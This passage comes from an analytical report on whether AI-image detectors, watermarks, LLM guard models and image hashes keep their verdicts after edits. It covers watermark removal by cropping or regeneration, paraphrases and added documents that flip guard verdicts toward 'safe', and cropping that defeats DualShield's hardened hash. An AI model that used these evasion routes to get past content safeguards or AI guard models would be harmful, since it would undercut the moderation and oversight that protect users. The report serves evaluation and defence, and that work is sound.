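Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that the watermark should survive common edits but heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Whether these crops were heavy depends partly on whether "size" means area or width. If it means area, keeping half of a picture requires trimming only about 15% from each of its four sides. Cropping a widescreen picture at full height to the vertical shape of a phone screen keeps about 32% of the area, and many people crop this much to post a picture as a story.

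Meta's claim and the Reuters result can both be true, since the watermark may survive light crops but often fail on tighter ones. The European Code's entry for cropping doesn't say how tight a crop the watermark must survive. It would be more useful if it did, for example by requiring the watermark reader to find the mark in 95% of crops that keep a third of the image's area.

Meta could catch more cropped pictures by accepting weaker signals, but this would increase false matches. With the simplified watermark, lowering the threshold from 4.75 to 4 would usually be enough to detect the picture cropped to a third. But it would also falsely match about one in 32,000 unmarked pictures, instead of one in a million. False matches matter a great deal in politics. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians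 as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

### One edit at different strengths

Plotting a detector's accuracy against the strength of an edit gives much more information than marking each edit as a pass or fail. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces a detector called CuRe and compares it with four others on pictures from 20 sources. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of real and generated pictures that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

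| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuRe | 92.8% | 93.1% | 92.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 89.1% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 74.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 82.0% | 77.2% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 72.0% | 71.1% | 67.7% | 64.7% |

CuRe and GAPL are 4 points apart at compression quality 90 and almost 16 points apart at quality 30. A company that tested compression only at quality 90 would see little reason to prefer one over the other.

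Resizing is more complicated because some detectors do worse on enlarged pictures and others on shrunken ones. GAPL scored 92.7% on pictures shrunk to half size but 85.7% on pictures enlarged to one and a half times their size. DDA scored 75.4% on the shrunken pictures and 86.9% on the enlarged ones. GAPL would therefore rank far ahead of DDA in a test that only shrank pictures, but slightly behind it in one that only enlarged them.

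CuRe's nearly flat curve is encouraging, partly because its developers did not retrain it for the edits in the test. They blended real and generated pictures in random proportions and trained a network to estimate those proportions, which seems to have taught it to use evidence that compression doesn't easily remove. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports another detector whose balanced accuracy stayed above 90% after strong blur, compression to quality 65 or shrinking to half size. Some recent detectors can therefore withstand the most common edits one at a time.

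Combinations of edits seem to be harder. CuRe scored only 79.7% on RealChain, a collection that includes pictures degraded in several ways in a row, though this was the best result of the ten detectors tested. RealChain also contains different pictures and generators, so the edits may not explain the whole difference.

### Combined edits in the NTIRE challenge

A 2026 competition tested combinations of edits on a larger scale (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*). Its dataset contained 108,750 real pictures and 185,750 generated by 42 generators. The organisers used 36 transformations, from simple blur to attacks that erase watermarks. They edited half of the test pictures, applying one to five transformations in a row to each, drawn from different groups and at random strengths. The competition had 511 registered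 participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions.

The organisers scored each detector by its ROC AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows five of the nine teams with published scores.

| Team | Rank | Unedited pictures | Edited pictures |
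|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 1 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | 2 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| vincentlc | 5 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| Shallow Real | 9 | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Shallow Real's detector was almost as good as the winner's on unedited pictures, but it came ninth because it did much worse on edited ones. Accuracy on unedited pictures is therefore a poor guide to which detector a platform should choose.

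Even a drop as small as the winner's, from 0.997 to 0.972, could matter a lot in practice. Suppose the scores for real and generated pictures follow bell curves of equal width, and a platform sets its threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of real pictures. The winning detector would then catch about 95% of unedited fakes but only about 65% of edited ones. These percentages are rough because the actual curves may have other shapes.

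Good results can also take a lot of computing power. Ant International's system, which combined two networks with seven billion parameters each, processed about 2.2 pictures a second on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, a platform that received 100 million pictures a day would need more than 500 of those processors running constantly.

The competition partly tested whether detectors could handle edits that their developers had not prepared for. The organisers gave the teams code for 12 transformations but used 24 in the final private test, so at least half of the test's transformations were not in the supplied code. But the teams could work out what else to expect by looking at pictures from earlier stages. Xia and colleagues, whose team came third, did this. They added several kinds of edit to their training, including speckled noise and the wavy patterns that appear when someone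 photographs a screen, and made the edits stronger.

In a smaller version of their system, adding new kinds of edit and making the edits stronger raised the ROC AUC on the public test only from 0.893 to 0.896. Adding other collections of pictures to the training data brought it to about 0.927, and switching to a larger pretrained network brought it to about 0.952. Those scores cover unedited pictures too, so part of the improvement came from recognising more generators. Xia and colleagues also found that strengthening the training edits improved performance up to a point, then reduced it.

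### Does training on listed edits help with unlisted ones?

Developers can train a detector on every edit in a regulator's list. If the detector learned to ignore harmless edits in general, the list would only need to contain a good sample of them. Developers can check whether it did by testing it on held-out transformations, which are edits they did not use in training.

Many of the same researchers built the most thorough test of this kind. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, assembled 1.43 million real and generated pictures and 35 transformations, each at five strengths. They trained one set of detectors on pictures that they had altered with familiar edits, namely JPEG compression, blur, noise, cropping and colour changes. They held out several newer or more complicated kinds:

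- neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress a picture and reconstruct it
- repeated compression, in which a picture goes through two to five rounds, sometimes in different formats
- adversarial attacks, including one that removes watermarks
- invisible watermarks, which change a picture's pixels slightly and so count as an edit from a detector's point of view.

As in the NTIRE challenge, each test picture went through a random chain of edits. The researchers also tested existing detectors without further training, and vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that can answer questions about pictures. The table shows each group's average ROC AUC on the hardest subset.

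| Group | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors trained on REALIS | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Vision-language models | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Existing detectors, no further training | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The detectors trained on the listed edits did best, but their advantage over guessing still fell from 0.37 to 0.15, about 41% of what it had been. The vision-language models kept about 39% of theirs, although the researchers had not trained them on any of these edits. So the trained detectors' lead on edited pictures may come more from what they had learned about generated pictures in general than from practice with the edits.

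The best trained detector scored 0.752 on the edited pictures. By the same bell-curve estimate, it would catch only about 9% of the generated pictures if a platform let it wrongly flag 1% of real ones.

Even when trained on the same list of edits, some types of detector were much more robust than others. Four of the trained detectors scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on unedited pictures, but their scores on edited pictures ranged from 0.59 to 0.75. UFD (also called UnivFD), which uses features from a large pretrained network, was the most robust, and SPAI, which examines the mix of fine and broad patterns in a picture, was the least.

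REALIS doesn't show how much of the loss came from the held-out edits. Each picture received edits from one to five of ten groups, three of which were held out of training, and then had a 35% chance of getting a watermark. At those odds, about 78% of the edited pictures contained at least one held-out edit, but most of those also contained familiar edits, so the averages mix the effects of unfamiliar edits, combined edits and edit strength.

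The results for individual edits suggest that unfamiliarity wasn't the only problem. The greatest losses came from mixed recompression, glass blur (which also swaps nearby pixels) and shot noise, the grain in photographs taken in poor light. Mixed recompression was on the held-out list, but the other two are kinds of blur and noise. They did more damage than ordinary Gaussian blur and noise, so "blur" and "noise" are as vague on a list as "filtering". Changes to brightness and contrast did less harm.

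Repeated compression also shows why the order and number of edits matter. The training set included JPEG compression but not repeated JPEG compression, which caused large losses even at the lowest setting. Pictures undergo similar repeated compression when people download them from one app and post them to another. A developer could tick "compression" on a regulator's list without testing repeated compression.

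The edits also changed the kind of error detectors made. Repeated compression mainly made the conventional detectors miss more generated pictures, whereas neural compression mainly made them flag more real ones. Every group of edits made the vision-language model flag more real pictures and miss fewer generated ones. If a rule required only that detectors still find fakes after editing, a model could pass by calling almost everything fake.

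REALIS is a harsh test. Gushchin and colleagues write that moderate edits dominate, but the two highest strengths account for about 48% of the edits in the released pictures. The JPEG settings in REALIS run from quality 45 at the mildest to quality 7 at the strongest, while *Where Detectors Fail* used qualities between 65 and 95. Both papers report robustness to "JPEG compression", but their quality ranges don't overlap.

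In a separate experiment with 10,000 pictures, chains of edits lowered the average score of several vision-language models from about 0.84 to 0.71 at the mildest setting and to about 0.68 at the strongest. Most of the drop came from applying a chain at all rather than from increasing its severity, although even the mildest setting allowed some strong edits.

Other studies have found better results with single unfamiliar edits. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested edits that were absent from training. Four detectors lost about 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on average, while two others lost 17 and 28 points. The test used at most 300 pictures from each collection, so a one-point loss is about three pictures. But a 28-point loss is too large to be due to chance, so some detectors handle new edits much better than others.

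*Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) describes a detector that edits each picture and checks how consistent its network's response is. The detector worked well when it used the kinds of edit included in its network's training, but poorly when it used rotation, which the researchers had left out.

Developers can also let a detector adjust to the pictures it receives after release, so they don't have to predict every edit. With this approach, *DEDCA* (2026) reduced the average loss of accuracy across five common edits from 6.6 to 3.9 points. But the test applied each edit separately and at only one strength.

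On this evidence, training on a list of edits helps when a new edit is mild and damages the picture in a familiar way. It is much less reliable for chains of edits and for edits that leave new traces. A regulator testing a detector's robustness should therefore keep some of the test edits secret and change them regularly. If developers can study the test, as they could in the early stages of the NTIRE challenge, a good score may partly reflect how well they prepared for it.

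### When another model redraws the picture

Watermarks can also be removed by regeneration, in which a diffusion model redraws the picture, and this is hard to describe as an edit. It usually involves adding random noise to the picture and having the model remove it. The model fills in what the noise covered with plausible details. If the noise covered a faint watermark, the model is unlikely to restore it, because the picture looks just as natural without it.

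*When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) summarises the research on whether watermarks survive edits. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved that regeneration can remove invisible watermarks made of small changes to pixels. Studies in 2025 found that regenerating or editing pictures with diffusion models can severely weaken watermark detection.

Some newer watermarks do better. Designers can put the signal into the random noise from which a generator starts, so that it influences the picture's overall structure instead of only its pixel values. A model that redraws the scene faithfully may then copy the watermark too. However, the designer needs access to the generator. Google's SynthID instead marks finished pictures, an approach Gowal and colleagues chose partly because it works with any model.

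*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of this research, lists several recent watermarks that score highly after regeneration or other generative edits. But the scores come from different test protocols, so they don't show which watermark is best. The review treats surviving compression, content changes and regeneration as separate properties, because a watermark can have one without the others. It also describes an audit of watermarks for autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece. In that audit, a single marked picture could be enough for an attacker to remove or imitate the mark. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) offers a benchmark specifically for generative editing.

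Regeneration also makes it unclear what a watermark reader should report. Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded street with Meta's Muse Image and asks another company's model to redraw it. The new picture shows the same street, cars and water, and most people would call it the same picture, but the other company's model produced every pixel. If Meta's reader finds no watermark, it has either missed a picture that Meta's model designed or correctly reported that Meta's model did not draw this version. A label reading only "made with AI" would be right in either case, provided the second model adds a mark and the platform can read it. The review warns that different services may not recognise one another's marks.

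The question is harder if the original was a photograph of a real flood. If AI redraws it lightly, viewers might notice no change, and a news reader could still learn the same facts from it. But the correct output for a detector that identifies origin has changed from "camera" to "AI".

Neural codecs can cause this problem even without an attacker. They save space, so most people would list them under "compression". But the output image is partly a neural network's reconstruction, which may be why neural compression led the REALIS detectors to mistake more real photographs for generated ones. Light regeneration is similar, in that a network estimates what the pixels should be. The European Code nevertheless classes recompression as typical processing and regeneration as an attack.

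## Do text safety classifiers give the same verdict after a paraphrase?

Putting "paraphrase" on a list of meaning-preserving transformations is circular, because a paraphrase is by definition a rewording that keeps the meaning. To tell which rewordings qualify, we first have to decide what counts as the same meaning, which is what the list was supposed to define. Cropping an image avoids this problem because a crop is defined as keeping only the pixels between certain rows and columns. Anyone can check whether one file is a crop of another without knowing what the picture shows, and then ask separately whether the crop should change the verdict.

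Some narrower operations do have formulas, such as replacing a word with a listed synonym, but following the formula doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe a program that swapped words for supposed synonyms and turned a "riveting" film into a "baffling" one. They also point out that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable". A tester therefore always has to ask whether a change to a text matters. Someone testing an image classifier can avoid that question by changing each pixel too slightly for viewers to notice.

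A paraphrase can keep a text's meaning but change the correct verdict. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes its correct label. Similarly, a polite rewording of an insult may make the same claim but comply with a rule against abusive language.

### How often paraphrases changed the verdict

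*Guarding the Meaning*, by Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm, tested a small and a large version of each of three guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each model reads a chatbot's response and estimates the probability that it is safe. A response counts as safe if that probability is 0.5 or more.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for testing hate speech detection. The same model then paraphrased each response and discarded any paraphrases it classified as different in meaning from the original. The researchers also used two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked, one of ways to refuse a request and one of ways to agree with a user.

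One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The two don't mean exactly the same thing, because only the second calls the conversation unsafe. But both are refusals, and refusing is safe, so the second verdict is still wrong.

A classifier can fail like this and still have a good average score. The larger Llama Guard gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96 across different prompts, but on at least one prompt it scored that sentence 0.98 lower than the study's standard refusal.

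For the automatic paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos report the label flip rate, the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. They sorted the responses into three bands by the score of the original wording.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
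| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The high rates in the unsafe band, 36% to 75%, probably come from very few texts. The study doesn't report the number of texts in each band, but the unrounded figure of 35.71% for the smaller Granite model equals 5 out of 14, and 53.12% for the smaller ShieldGemma fits 17 out of 32. Multiples of those numbers would fit too, so this is only an inference. If the Granite figure does come from 14 texts, the true rate could be from about 13% to 65%. The safe band must be far larger, because a rate of 0.06% is possible only with at least 1,500 or so texts.

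Splitting the responses at 0.5 puts more of them on the unsafe side, but the results are similar. Depending on the model, 59% to 80% of the responses labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase labelled safe, while only 0.5% to 4.3% of those labelled safe had a paraphrase labelled unsafe. Part of this difference may be regression to the mean. Most responses scored as safe, so paraphrases of a response that scored unusually low partly because of its wording would tend to score higher.

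The label flip rate also doesn't show which verdict was right. If a model wrongly flags a harmless response and then passes a paraphrase of it, the flip corrects a mistake.

### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the models to give every version of a response the same score. For n versions with scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a target score p̂ and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

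L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The target comes from the model's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. But the training therefore provides no information about which of two conflicting verdicts is correct.

The simplest training target is the mean score. Suppose five versions of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.60, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. Their mean is about 0.71, so training moves the only correct score, 0.20, towards "safe". In the experiment, averaging made the verdicts steadier largely by raising the scores, and some models no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test with human safety labels, fell by about 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

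The researchers' preferred target depends on how the scores are spread:

- If a few versions score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority.
- If a few versions score much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

They measure the spread on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), using quartiles so that one extreme score has little influence. The rule is cautious when the model scores most wordings as unsafe, but otherwise it can be less cautious than averaging. For the harmful response in the example, it would set the target at 0.92.

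It still worked better than averaging. Across the six models, the average flip rate fell from 36% to 15%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of them. But the average flip rate gives each band equal weight, so the few texts in the unsafe band count as much as the many in the safe band. When the researchers split the responses at 0.5, flips from safe to unsafe became more common in five of the six models, although they stayed below 4%. Greater consistency also didn't guarantee accuracy. The larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell by almost half, but it was right on only 49% of the BeaverTails test, up from 48%.

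Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar wording, using responses rewritten in four new styles: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table shows the flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58% → 37% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 85% → 27% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
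| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20% → 17% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27% → 17% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% → 18% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% → 25% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

All six models improved in the unsafe band, but three got worse in the safe band, including both versions of Llama Guard. The improvements are hard to interpret because training changes the scores of the original responses, which moves some of them into different bands. For example, the larger Llama Guard's flip rate in the unsafe band fell, but its figures are consistent with 7 flips out of 12 before training and 10 out of 27 afterwards, which would mean the number of flips rose.

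A few of the study's examples show that training improved some verdicts and worsened others. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave a low safety score to a demand that people with mental disabilities be kept away from society, but scored a version in formal, official language at 0.87. Training reduced that to 0.25, a clear improvement. Before training, the model also scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. These aren't really paraphrases, since the second allows authorised people to enter. After training, the second scored 0.44, so the model now flagged what looks like an ordinary security instruction.

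### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

That example got past the filter, which was the same language model that wrote the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The body of the paper reports a precision of over 90% on very similar pairs, but the appendix gives 64% at the standard the researchers say they adopted, a human rating of at least 4. Of the 301 pairs the model labelled as having the same meaning, people had rated 108 below 4. Precision reached 92% only when the researchers limited matches to the model's most confident answers, which missed more than 93% of the genuine matches.

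The 64% figure may be too low for the actual experiment. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were genuine matches, whereas most of a model's paraphrases probably are. If 80% were genuine and the filter made mistakes at the same rates, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would be correct. But a model may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than at comparing unrelated sentences. Even a few bad paraphrases matter, because a single changed verdict counts as a flip. With ten paraphrases per response and 4% of them wrong, about a third of the responses would have at least one bad paraphrase.

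Other tests have similar problems. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts to find out when a language model accepts one harmless wording but refuses another. The paraphrasing methods include "keyword softening or hardening", but replacing a mild word with an alarming one might be a change that a safety system should notice.

Researchers had learned to distrust automatic checks of meaning some years earlier. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Human labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs in a logic task, which suggested that the classifiers' changed answers were mistakes.

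Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of a second program 2.70, both well below the 4 that the researchers required. They then made TextFooler's similarity limits stricter and added a grammar checker, which raised the ratings to about 4. With those limits, the program changed the classifier's answer for only 5% to 15% of texts, down from 85% to 95%. Much of the apparent weakness had come from edits that people didn't accept as harmless. But some real failures remained, such as a classifier that changed its answer from negative to positive when "film" became "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

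In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger check with 378 people, more than 3,000 short reviews and nine word-replacement programs. People gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.8% of the original reviews but only 71.9% of the altered ones. On average, they rated how well the altered reviews preserved the meaning at 2.11 out of 4, where 2 meant "somehow" and 3 meant "almost".

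People gave the expected label to 55% of the reviews altered by the two worst programs, little better than guessing, and to 87.5% of those altered by the best, about the same as for unaltered reviews. A list entry for "synonym replacement" would cover all nine programs, including the worst. Limiting how many words a program may change wouldn't solve the problem, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between that number and whether people still gave the expected label. Changing more words did lower the ratings for preserved meaning, so whether an edit counts as meaning-preserving can depend on whether it is judged by those ratings or by the labels people give.

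### Better paraphrases and a control for noise

Newer language models write much better paraphrases than the word-replacement programs did. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used a newer model to reword a safety policy, then gave both versions to models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including how strongly it forbade something, what it covered and what exceptions it allowed. A rewrite passed only if all three agreed that none of the six had changed, and 97% passed at the first attempt.

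The researchers also gave each model the same prompt several times. Two identical runs of GPT-5.4-mini disagreed 6.8% of the time, so most of its apparent sensitivity to wording was noise. With noise subtracted, the rewrites changed 1.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, about 3.5% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and DeepSeek-V3.2's, and 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond noise.

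Some rewrites had larger effects than these averages. Excluding noise, restructuring the policy's sentences, for example from active to passive, changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts, and moving the policy's exceptions to a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that moving the exceptions may change which rule stands out to a reader, even though the rules are the same. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, but these figures include noise.

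Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found even smaller effects from rewording in English. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and the agent's actions so far. They reworded only the request. Two AI judges checked each new version, and a person read every English one. As a control, the researchers added a space at the end and removed double spaces, which could not affect the meaning.

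That control alone changed 12.7% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 1.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. Across six kinds of English rewording, each general-purpose model changed its verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than under the control. For two models built to guard agents, the increases were 1.8 and 3.5 points.

Translating the request had a larger effect, which varied by language. Among the nine smallest guards, the average change beyond the control was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. The effect was also concentrated in a few requests. One guard blocked 12% of an agent's steps when a request for a Paris hotel was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish.

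These results suggest that stronger models mostly keep the same verdict after a careful paraphrase, but they don't contradict the high flip rates in *Guarding the Meaning*. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request and left the action under judgement unchanged, which is an easier test than rewording the text the guard judges. They also counted each verdict separately, whereas a label flip rate counts a response if any of its paraphrases changes the label. A guard can also pass their test by ignoring the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict after a rewording, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request.

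### Is added context a harmless change?

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add what they find to the user's question before answering. A guard model may then see the documents as well as the question. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five related Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. They tested how this affected three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models that they had adapted as guards.

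The passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The researchers also tested verdicts on 54,179 chatbot answers, and 8.4% of those verdicts changed. They checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

She and her colleagues did not subtract noise from these rates, which matters because gpt-oss-120b was unstable in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's control. But noise alone should produce about as many corrections as new mistakes. For every guard, at least 61% of the changed verdicts on harmful questions were new mistakes, so the passages had an effect.

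The documents seem to have made the guards more inclined to say "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of the verdicts changed. A third of those changes were mistakes, and the rest corrected false alarms. A single passage could change many verdicts, and randomly chosen passages changed them too. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the changes by only 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were mistakes.

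These results count as failures only if the documents should not affect the verdict. She and colleagues assume that adding harmless documents doesn't change whether a question or answer is safe. This is reasonable for most of their test, because the questions came from collections of clearly harmful requests and the passages were general encyclopedia text. Adding a Wikipedia article after a plainly harmful request doesn't make the request acceptable. In the main test, though, the documents were part of the user's message, which the guard was told to assess, so a guard that gave them some weight was partly following its instructions.

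The assumption fails for ambiguous questions. Suppose someone asks, "How do I kill it without anyone noticing?" If the document is a manual for managing background programs on a computer, the question is almost certainly harmless. If it is an email complaining about a neighbour's dog, the question is alarming. Each document is harmless by itself, but a guard that ignored both would have to give the same verdict in both cases. An engineer could list "adding a document" as a harmless change only if the document doesn't affect the question's meaning. Checking that condition requires reading the two together and judging what the person wants, which is the guard model's task.

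## Can proofs or learned similarity measures do better than a list?

A mathematical proof can cover every edit within a stated limit, including edits nobody has thought of, while a test covers only the edits somebody tried. Learned similarity measures also avoid a list, by estimating how alike two items seem to people, whatever edit separates them.

### How a vote over noisy copies gives a guarantee

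Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the safeguard on each copy and returns the majority verdict. A small change to the picture can shift this vote only a little, so we can calculate how much change the verdict is guaranteed to withstand.

1. Treat the picture as a long list of numbers from 0 to 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number.
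2. Add noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each number. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture. Let p be the share of the cloud on which the safeguard says "match".
3. Suppose someone alters the picture. Square the change in each number, add the squares and take the square root. This gives the distance r that the picture has moved. The cloud moves the same distance and keeps its shape.
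4. The points on which the safeguard says "match" could form a region of any shape. The vote falls most if the region has a flat edge at right angles to the movement. In that worst case only the position along the line of movement matters, so the cloud reduces to a single bell curve.
5. A share p of that curve lies below the point σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations and Φ converts it back. The edge is therefore that far from the original picture. After the picture moves r towards it, the share still on the "match" side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
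6. This share stays above one half, so the majority verdict stays the same, as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if σ is 0.25 and 88.5% of the noisy copies match, Φ⁻¹(0.885) is about 1.2 and R is about 0.30. No alteration smaller than R can reverse the majority, however much the attacker knows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this guarantee in 2019.

The guarantee applies to the vote, but the underlying safeguard is as easy to fool as before. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p falls. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that ordinary classifiers perform badly with this kind of noise, and that one remedy is to train them on noisy pictures.

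### DualShield's two defences

*Double Down on Defense* applies randomised smoothing to hash matching. Its system, DualShield, adds noise to both the known picture and the upload, compares their fingerprints and repeats this thousands of times. It also "hardens" each known picture before publication by altering it slightly so that later copies match it more reliably. The researchers tested eight learned hashes, including NeuralHash, on 300 pictures each. The table shows averages across the eight hashes.

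| Version | White-box attacks that succeeded | Black-box attacks that succeeded | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hash | 98.6% | 20.6% | none for six of the eight |
| Noisy vote only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Noisy vote and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Hardening accounts for much of the improvement, and almost all of it against black-box attacks, but it works only if the attacker starts from the hardened picture. A photo agency could harden its pictures before selling them, but a platform can't do this for abuse images because offenders already have the originals. The middle row is the relevant one for abuse images, and in it the vote barely helped against black-box attackers.

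The attacks were much larger than the certified radius. The researchers allowed total distances of 40, 90 and 180, or typical changes of about 12, 26 and 52 grey levels per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. With both defences, white-box attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where they badly degraded the pictures. These results are good, but they come from tests rather than proofs, so a better attack could succeed more often.

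The certified radius, within which no attack can change the result, has a maximum that depends little on the hash. DualShield uses noise with a σ of 0.10 and estimates p, the probability of a match, from 5,000 noisy comparisons. Even if all 5,000 match, p could be as low as 0.9986, since a hash with that p would still match 5,000 times in a row about one time in 1,000. At the study's confidence level of 99.9%, the largest radius DualShield can certify is therefore 0.10 × 2.993, or 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that. Doubling the maximum without adding more noise would take more than six billion comparisons for each pair of pictures.

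Even 5,000 comparisons per known picture are a lot for a platform, because checking one upload against a database of a million pictures would take about five billion. The platform could first use plain matching to choose likely candidates, but a picture altered to evade plain matching would then never reach the certified step.

### What a distance of 0.3 covers

DualShield resizes pictures to 512 × 512 pixels, so each has 786,432 colour values. Brightening every value by one grey level, which nobody would notice, moves the picture a distance of √786,432 × 1/255 ≈ 3.5, almost 12 times the certified radius. For a 224 × 224 picture, the distance would be about 1.5, still five times the radius.

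The certificate covers any change of one grey level to about 5,800 of the values, less than 1% of the total. Saving the picture as a JPEG normally changes it far more than that. Almost every edit on the European Code's list is therefore outside the certificate, including the mildest.

A much larger radius would also cover dangerous edits. Brightening the picture by 12 grey levels is a modest edit that a matcher should ignore, and it moves the picture by about 42. A radius large enough to cover that brightening would also let someone change 580 pixels from black to white. Changing that many pixels is more than enough to erase "not" from the line "This does not cure infections" in small print on the charity's photograph of bleach.

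The certificate also doesn't cover crops or rotations, and DualShield made several hashes worse at handling them. The table shows the share of copies the matcher missed after a rotation of 2 degrees and after the mildest crop tested, which kept 90% of each side.

| Hash | Crop, original | Crop, DualShield | Rotation, original | Rotation, DualShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 2% | 79% | 1% | 69% |
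| NeuralHash | 0% | 27% | 0% | 14% |
| SimDINO | 1% | 23% | 0% | 19% |
| ViT2Hash | 1% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| DINOHash | 1% | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| HybridHash | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

White-box attacks on SSCD with DualShield succeeded only 3.3% of the time, but anyone with a phone could evade it about 80% of the time by cropping the image's edges. A regulator who saw only the attack results and the certificate would think SSCD had become much safer.

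### A hash trained to be provable

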